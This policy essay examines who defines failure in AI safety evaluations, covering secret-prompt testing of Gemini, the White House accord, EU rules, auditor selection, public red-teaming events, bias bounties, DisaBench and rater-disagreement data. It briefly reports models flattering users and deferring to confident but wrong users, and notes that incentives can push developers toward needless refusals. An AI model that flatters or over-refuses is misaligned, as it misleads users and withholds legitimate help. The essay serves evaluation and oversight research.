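Although the prompts were secret, AVERI did not have a free choice of what to test. It drew them from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that already divided harm into categories. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium of which Google is a founding member, and its categories are public. AVERI chose which prompts to use and judged the answers, but most of its list of harms came from the benchmark.

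Singapore's institute had more influence over the objectives because it used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A public body that knows the country is well placed to decide what is harmful there, and an international benchmark could easily miss a slur or religious insult that only Singaporeans would recognise. However, a failure rate on Singapore's prompts can't be compared with a rate on AILuminate's, whereas two models tested on AILuminate at least face the same categories.

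Isaac and colleagues compare the test to an exam, in which a student who has seen the questions can get a perfect score that means nothing. But students normally get a syllabus before an exam and a mark afterwards. An assessor can likewise publish its definitions of harm and keep only the prompts secret.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini, which is defensible for a first trial of the technology. As a result, readers know that the test was hard to cheat on, but not whether the model did well.

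Secrecy also makes the grading harder to dispute. If AVERI had counted an obvious parody as dangerous misinformation, Google couldn't have read the answer and objected. Judges make this kind of mistake often enough for that to be a real problem. An assessor could show the developer a random sample of graded answers afterwards and retire the prompts that produced them, which is one reason to keep a large reserve of prompts.

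### How much the assessors still had to trust Google

The arrangement still required some trust. Google couldn't run the model entirely on public code without a great deal of engineering, so some of its code stayed hidden, and the two sides couldn't inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence of which code was running. Outsiders can't rebuild the system software to confirm that it is what Google says it is.

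None of this suggests that Google cheated, and secretly copying the prompts would have been a strange risk to take in a demonstration. The possibility of copying would matter more in a test that could block a release. The assessor would then want someone other than the developer to verify the evidence, or at least to own the machine.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also fits on a single graphics processor and was already a year old. A larger model would need many processors with the same protection, and the partners name this as their next goal. According to MINT Research, the technical report puts the computing overhead under 5%. Most of the expense came from legal work and code review, so the procedure should get cheaper if organisations can reuse the agreements.

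AVERI took no payment for the test. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. This policy is stricter than most audit firms' policies. But like OpenAI's unpaid assessors, AVERI still needs the developer's permission for its next test. A law could reduce that dependence by requiring developers to give assessors access.

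### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which runs the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

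The accord names some subjects for the controls, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without anyone intending it. The company designs the controls within those subjects, and the auditor checks them. An auditor could correctly report that every control works while the model does something harmful that none of them covers.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The signatories chose these dates, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to argue for better standards, but it would then be auditing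 the company against standards it had advised on.

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns about that conflict in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Reviews by a firm that helped design the controls deserve scrutiny, and so do favourable reports with a narrow scope. Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

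Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit if companies had to buy more of it and if accreditation kept out competitors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar plea, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest in the rules they want, but they are right about the risk, because a developer who can choose any auditor has little reason to choose a strict one.

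Brundage has suggested the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Letting a company select its auditor can greatly raise its chance of a favourable report, even if the fee stays the same. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit a company, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding its controls adequate. If somebody else assigns a firm at random, the company has a 30% chance of a favourable report. If the company can predict each firm's verdict and choose accordingly, its chance rises to about 83%, because only one of the five needs to approve.

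Brundage has also suggested that developers pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between a company's money and its audit results, although auditors would still rely on the industry as a whole. A public budget would avoid that reliance, but auditors would then depend on the government that sets it.

The accord leaves selection with the company and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry self-regulation, though the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could stop each company from inventing its own definition of failure, but the companies would still choose that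 definition together.

### Laws, codes and bills

Other arrangements give outsiders somewhat more control, at least on paper:

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who defines a failure |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company, within some named subjects |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company, from qualified independent evaluators | The code names four risks, and the company sets the thresholds |
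| Paris Call | Presumably the company | No common risk limits |
| Pending US bills | A federal regulator would set up evaluations | Mostly the regulator, but one bill has no binding safety standards |

Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in 2025, requires signatories to test for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other large-scale risks. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified after a proper search. The developer chooses the evaluators and decides how much risk is acceptable.

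Developers have left themselves wide discretion over that second decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words that can't be measured, such as "severe". An outside evaluator deciding whether a model crossed such a threshold will have to invent a definition or ask the developer for one.

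The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. A low score therefore partly shows that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a policy should contain. The companies may also do more than they put in writing. But the complaint about vague thresholds doesn't depend on the scores, since anyone can check whether a policy defines "severe".

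California's SB 53 could make the vagueness worse. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" is harder to fine than one with a precise policy, so companies' lawyers will probably prefer vague wording. AI Village gave developers the same reason to claim less when it judged OLMo against its model card.

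Starting in 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary. This makes an audit harder to avoid, but the developer still hires the auditor.

The Paris Call is weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. A signatory could therefore skip a test and say that testing wasn't appropriate.

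Three bills before the US Congress would give developers less say over what counts as a failure. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could have the power to block a model but no settled rule for when to use that power.

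### When the official list is too short

A government can leave out harms just as a developer can. The EU code's four named risks are mostly about disasters, which makes sense in a law about large-scale risk. They don't obviously cover a chatbot that gives false legal advice or holds a romantic conversation with a child. A developer could argue either way about whether GPT-4o's flattery counts as harmful manipulation, one of the four risks. The term seems to cover it, but the code is mainly concerned with attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers.

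An official list can also discourage companies from testing for other risks. Once they can comply by testing for four, a manager will find it hard to justify paying to test for a fifth. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks and concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. The companies' policies predate most of the legal duties, so the law didn't cause this narrow focus, but a fixed list could entrench it.

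The code's requirement to look for other risks helps only if somebody checks that the company made a serious attempt. DORA's mechanism is better because each test must use fresh threat intelligence from outside the firm. An AI regulator could reserve part of every test for harms that an outside body chooses from recent incidents.

Governments can be secretive about their criteria as well. In June 2026 an executive order led to a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews advanced models. That September, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it, objecting in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the process is confidential. Officials have good reasons to keep test prompts secret, especially ones about weapons. But if they also hide their criteria, outsiders can't tell a strict review from a lenient one, or notice that the government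 has left something out.

### Complaints about the evaluators

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. It also reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI causing human extinction.

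Some outside evaluators have personal ties to developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from the leading developers. Others in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judge what models can do. That's true, but an evaluator who has friends at a developer, or may want a job there, can be lenient without taking its money.

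The two complaints imply opposite biases. Friends of a developer might overlook its failures, while people who expect a catastrophe might exaggerate them. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either description very well, since METR agreed that the current risk was low but sharply criticised the evidence for that conclusion. Two reviews can't rule out bias, but they are better evidence about METR's judgment than its employees' social circles are.

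Ideology probably affects what evaluators test more than how they read a transcript. Someone who worries about AI takeover will look for models that deceive their developers, and may pay little attention to bad medical advice. Other evaluators have different priorities. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. That's a fair criticism, and also what one would expect from a company that evaluates AI systems for clients and does a lot of security work.

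White House officials seem to favor leaving the job to the companies. One told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Developers do know their models best, but they still have a conflict of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have the knowledge and no reason to be lenient, but they would benefit from finding failures, and few developers would give a rival that much access to their secrets.

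The agreed scope limited the findings of the Hugging Face investigation more clearly than anyone's beliefs did. According to MINT Research, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen during training and how to address it. Evaluators with no connection to effective altruism would have had to leave out the same questions under the same terms.

A client or regulator worried about an assessor's ideology can appoint two assessors with different concerns and have each publish its failure criterion before testing starts. Critics could then point out a harm that an assessor had left out or defined too broadly while there was still time to change the criterion.

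## Having users and affected people set the objectives

Two assessors with different concerns can still miss a harm that neither of them would suffer. A blind person who asks a chatbot how to fry an egg may spot a dangerous answer that a security specialist would accept. That's a good reason to let the people who use a system, or are harmed by it, help decide what counts as a failure.

People invited to attack an AI system don't decide what counts as a failure if someone else has already written the list of harms, however many of them take part.

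### 2,244 attackers and 21 challenges

The 2023 DEF CON event gave the public plenty of attacking to do and little say over what to look for. In two and a half days, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the eight models. They submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides print 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.)

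The wording of the 21 challenges determined much of what could count as a failure. Five asked for false or defamatory statements that someone could check on Wikipedia. This makes grading fairer, but it might have excluded an invented local eviction rule. In the challenge on stereotypes, the model had to say something "factually incorrect" about a person because of their group. A reply that pitied a disabled user wouldn't have met that criterion, since pity isn't a factual error. Two challenges asked only for "a harmful response", which gave participants more freedom to decide what was harmful, though a grader still had to accept the result.

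The credit card challenge was the most popular, followed by the one on bad maths, with 1,668 conversations. Only 191 conversations tested whether a model treated similar questions about a majority and a minority differently. These numbers are weak evidence of which harms people cared about, because participants were competing for points and the top three each won a graphics card.

The companies also had some influence over the report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its executive summary, which lists Cohere and Google among the authors' employers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists both among the eight developers whose models were tested. The authors say they worked independently, but the event's partners, including companies, saw the report before publication.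 The dataset omits the developer's name from each conversation, so readers can't tell whose model failed, though the eight competitors might not have taken part otherwise.

One finding fell outside the listed challenges. Models tended to agree with users who spoke with authority, even when those users were wrong, and ordinary people could trigger this by accident. This behavior resembles the flattery that OpenAI's release tests missed two years later. People working from a fixed list can apparently still find something new if somebody reads the transcripts with an open mind.

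Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, including this one. They argue that such events only let the public evaluate systems that companies have already built. A participant can show that a therapy chatbot gives bad advice, for example, but has no say in whether anyone should have built it.

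### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter had let outsiders choose which harm to look for two years before that DEF CON event. This began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), users spent the weekend testing the cropping on people of different races, genders and ages. Twitter's own study later confirmed racial and gender bias, and the company began to move away from the technique.

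In July 2021, Twitter shared the code and offered prizes to anyone who could show further harms. Its announcement, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), asked entrants to build their own assessment using quantitative and qualitative methods. They had about a week. Four named judges then scored the entries under a published rubric, which covered the type of harm, the damage and the number of users affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021). Rumman Chowdhury, who led the project, said building the rubric was the hardest part.

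PetaPixel's *Twitter's Algorithm Found to Favor Photos of Young, Pretty White People* (2021) reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the model preferred faces that looked slim and young, with lighter or warmer skin. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (2021) quotes Twitter on the other prizes. The second-placed entry found that the model cropped elderly and disabled people out of photos. The third used bilingual memes to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic, and another entry found a preference for emoji with light skin. Someone who posts in Arabic is much more likely to think of testing memes than a team looking for racial bias in faces.

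Entrants therefore had real influence over what counted as a harm, but Twitter kept the final say through the rubric and its choice of judges. Scoring by the number of users affected also puts small groups at a disadvantage. The stakes were low because Twitter was already giving up the cropping model. It called the contest a one-off and warned that it would close any similar report sent to its regular security bounty as "Not Applicable".

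Later bounties gave entrants less of that influence. Bias Buccaneers, a project set up to run more bounties, attracted Microsoft, Oracle and Twitter to its first contest, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the 2023 DEF CON event, then announced a series of ten. In the first, entrants had to predict whether a prompt would produce a problem with factuality, bias or misdirection. Those categories came from the DEF CON analysis, so entrants did not have to argue for a harm of their own.

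The Algorithmic Justice League, which studies and campaigns against harm from algorithms, has examined whether bounties suit this purpose. It found that bounty platforms tend to favour the companies that pay them, for example in deciding whether a report can become public. It also warned against programmes that prize technical skill and exclude community advocates. Twitter's contest had this problem, since an Arabic speaker who couldn't program might have been the first to notice the cropping but still have struggled to enter.

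### Auditing a classifier against one person's judgement

In 2022, Lam and colleagues introduced an auditing method for people without technical training, who used it to test a toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments. Each user rated some comments, and a model trained on those ratings predicted how they would rate the rest. The user then looked for patterns in where the predictions and the classifier disagreed. According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), the study showed that community members could lead a large investigation if they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and presenting it.

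This gives each person their own failure criterion, which avoids the problem of combining different views, but it depends on how well the model predicts the user's judgments. Suppose a user would disagree with the classifier on 500 of 10,000 comments, and the model predicts the user's judgment correctly 90% of the time. It would flag 450 of the real disagreements and wrongly flag another 950 comments. The user would consider only about a third of the flagged comments to be failures, so they have to read the comments before complaining about them.

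Researchers have since adapted the idea to chatbots and to particular communities. *MonitrLLM* describes a system that collects people's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what they wanted and whether they thought they got it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes audit tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i because few existing tools suited the harms that a specific community experiences.

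### Disabled people with a veto

The most thorough recent attempt to let affected people help decide which harms to test for is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a set of tests for harm to disabled people. More than 100 disabled people took part in five online workshops of an hour each. They and a group of red-teamers looked for failures in several models without starting from an existing list. In five further sessions, they turned the results into twelve categories of harm. Each category had to describe something models actually do, and the disabled contributors could veto any that didn't seem meaningful to them.

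The categories look very different from a list borrowed from content moderation. They include pity, advice to hide a disability, and replies that reinforce a harmful habit, such as a full list of what could go wrong outside, given to someone afraid to leave the house. Another is "digital strain", meaning a reply so long or badly organised that some people can't process it.

The team wrote 175 prompts, including 81 ordinary questions with no attack, and sent them to three models. Four people with experience of disability did most of the labelling, two to each reply, without knowing which model had written it. After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the 525 replies were labelled harmful. For the ordinary questions, the rate was 13.9%.

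OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful replies, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Neither tool is meant to recognize that a blind person shouldn't touch a hot pan, so this isn't a fair test of them. The result mainly shows that a developer who used only such tools would report almost no harm to disabled people.

All three authors work at Microsoft, whose model, Phi-4, had the lowest harm rate. Hiding the models' names makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. The authors admit that working for a developer might still have drawn them towards harms that a company can easily fix. They also didn't compare their list with one written by experts alone.

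Affected people can also carry out the attacks. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many employers and families look down on. With 45 minutes each, the participants made 82 attempts in total to draw out this prejudice and judged the replies themselves. They counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to classify.

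Participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain districts wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and asked a chatbot to play such a parent on the phone to a friend. Few outsiders would have thought of that scene. But a developer could reasonably object that the chatbot was snobbish because the user had asked it to play a snob. The 63% success rate measures how often participants got what they were looking for, which is quite different from how often an ordinary user would encounter the prejudice.

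Participants' distress also rose sharply during the task, and they left thinking that others valued their group less, although their own self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, yet 14 said the session was too short. A counselling psychologist helped the researchers with the safeguards, and a company that copies the method without them would expose the people it claims to protect to harm from its testing.

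### What a majority vote removes

Affected people won't necessarily agree with each other. The two *DisaBench* labellers disagreed on 143 of the 525 replies, or 27%, and they agreed least about pity. Although disabled people had written the list, the fifth rater, who settled these disputes, knew red-teaming but had no experience of disability.

The published figures make it possible to work out what other rules would have done:

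| Rule for disputed replies | Replies counted as harmful | Share of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Count a reply only if both labellers flagged it | 67 | 12.8% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 | 23.6% |
| Count a reply if either labeller flagged it | 210 | 40.0% |

The failure rate more than triples across the rows, even though the transcripts and labels are the same. Someone who wants a low rate can include disabled people in every stage of the test and still get one by choosing the first rule.

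Larger panels usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which can hide one group's view. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected unusually good data on this in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 verdicts on each conversation, from 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

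Suppose that panel rates an invented conversation in which the chatbot makes a joke. Of the 23 Black raters, 20 (87%) call it unsafe, as do 16 (20%) of the other 81. In total, 36 of the 104 raters (35%) object, so the majority label is "safe". If ten out of 100 conversations contain a joke like this and get the same votes, they add nothing to the chatbot's failure rate, even though nearly every Black rater objects each time. If all 23 Black raters objected, at least 30 of the other raters would still have to agree to reach the 53 votes needed for a majority.

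Most labelling jobs use only three to five raters. If a company drew three at random from the same panel, it would get no Black rater about 47% of the time. At least two of the three would flag the joke in about 27% of draws, so the verdict would depend largely on which raters were drawn.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 cases of bias that other raters marked safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups followed consistent rules when they flagged items the majority had passed. Carelessness explains some disagreement, but random mistakes wouldn't produce consistent rules.

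Another option is to count a conversation as a failure whenever most of any one group objects to it. That would catch the joke, but a small group is more likely than a large one to reach a majority by chance. If each of the 13 multiracial raters had an independent one-in-three chance of flagging a conversation, at least seven would flag it about 10% of the time. At the same odds, the full panel would almost never reach a majority.

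*The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes another option, jury learning, in which the developer picks the make-up of an imagined jury and sees how its verdict changes. This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to pick the jury. A simpler remedy is to publish the failure rate for each group of raters next to the overall rate. In the invented case, readers would then see 87% and 20% instead of just "safe".

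### Where users need experts

The best argument for involving users is their knowledge of everyday harm. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that expert audits often miss serious problems that users find soon after release, sometimes because the auditors lack the cultural knowledge to look for them. The Twitter complaint is a good example.

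Experience helps much less with dangers that few people have encountered. Few users could tell whether a chatbot's reply about a virus contains a real step towards a weapon, or whether a model is hiding something from its developer. The DICES data give this worry some support. In 30% of the conversations, the developers' safety experts saw a problem and the majority of raters did not, while the reverse was true in 4%. Part of the gap may be due to the experts' strictness, since they write the company's guidelines. The sample also consisted of conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. Still, a company that replaced its experts with a majority vote of raters would probably have reported far fewer failures.

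Expert panels are the usual choice for technical harms. Singh and colleagues describe one in the AI Democracy Projects, where state and local election officials joined specialists in AI and elections to test five language models. The panel read the models' answers to the same election questions side by side and rated them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harm. An election official would immediately recognize a wrong registration deadline, which a voter may not notice until the real one has passed. Officials would also know which mistakes keep people from voting.

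The experts who judge a system's outputs needn't also choose the objectives. A chemist can say whether instructions for making a chemical would work, but has no special authority over how much testing they deserve compared with bad advice about benefits. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose that the people affected by a system help define the problem and the goal before specialists measure anything. This division of labour seems sensible, though theirs is a position paper and doesn't test it.

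### Who takes part

Volunteers rarely resemble the people they stand in for. The DEF CON participants were mostly people who go to hacker conferences, though SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students. *DisaBench* recruited its workshop participants through a disability network for employees, which is unlikely to reach disabled people without jobs. The Korean study rightly turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, but this may have excluded some of the people the prejudice had hurt most.

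Organisers also shape what participants find. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, November 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer people with backgrounds in AI worked in four groups to examine four kinds of system. The organisers picked the systems and supplied the categories of harm, which came from research on children's safety online. All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The researchers admit that the shared worksheets may have led the groups to that conclusion.

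Choosing people at random would reduce the bias towards enthusiasts, but it can leave out small groups. A random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. An organiser who wants that group represented has to recruit its members on purpose, which means deciding that it matters more than some other group of the same size.

Groups can also have conflicting objectives. Participants in the queer workshop worried that filters for "sexually explicit" images remove drag performers and transgender creators, while other users of the same site may want a stricter filter. Google faced a similar conflict in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Singh and colleagues write that people widely attributed these pictures to a hidden fix for the opposite problem, pictures that showed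 only white men as chief executives.

If every group could veto a reply, developers would be safest making their systems refuse many requests. Participants should therefore judge needless refusals too, including those that affect their own group.

The organiser still has power over the result, but can give some of it up by letting participants agree on a rule for settling disputes before anyone sees the labels. Once the labels exist, publishing the number of failures under several rules takes almost no extra work. Publishing the labels themselves is harder when the panel is small. *DisaBench* keeps its labels private to protect four people who drew on their own disabilities to make them.
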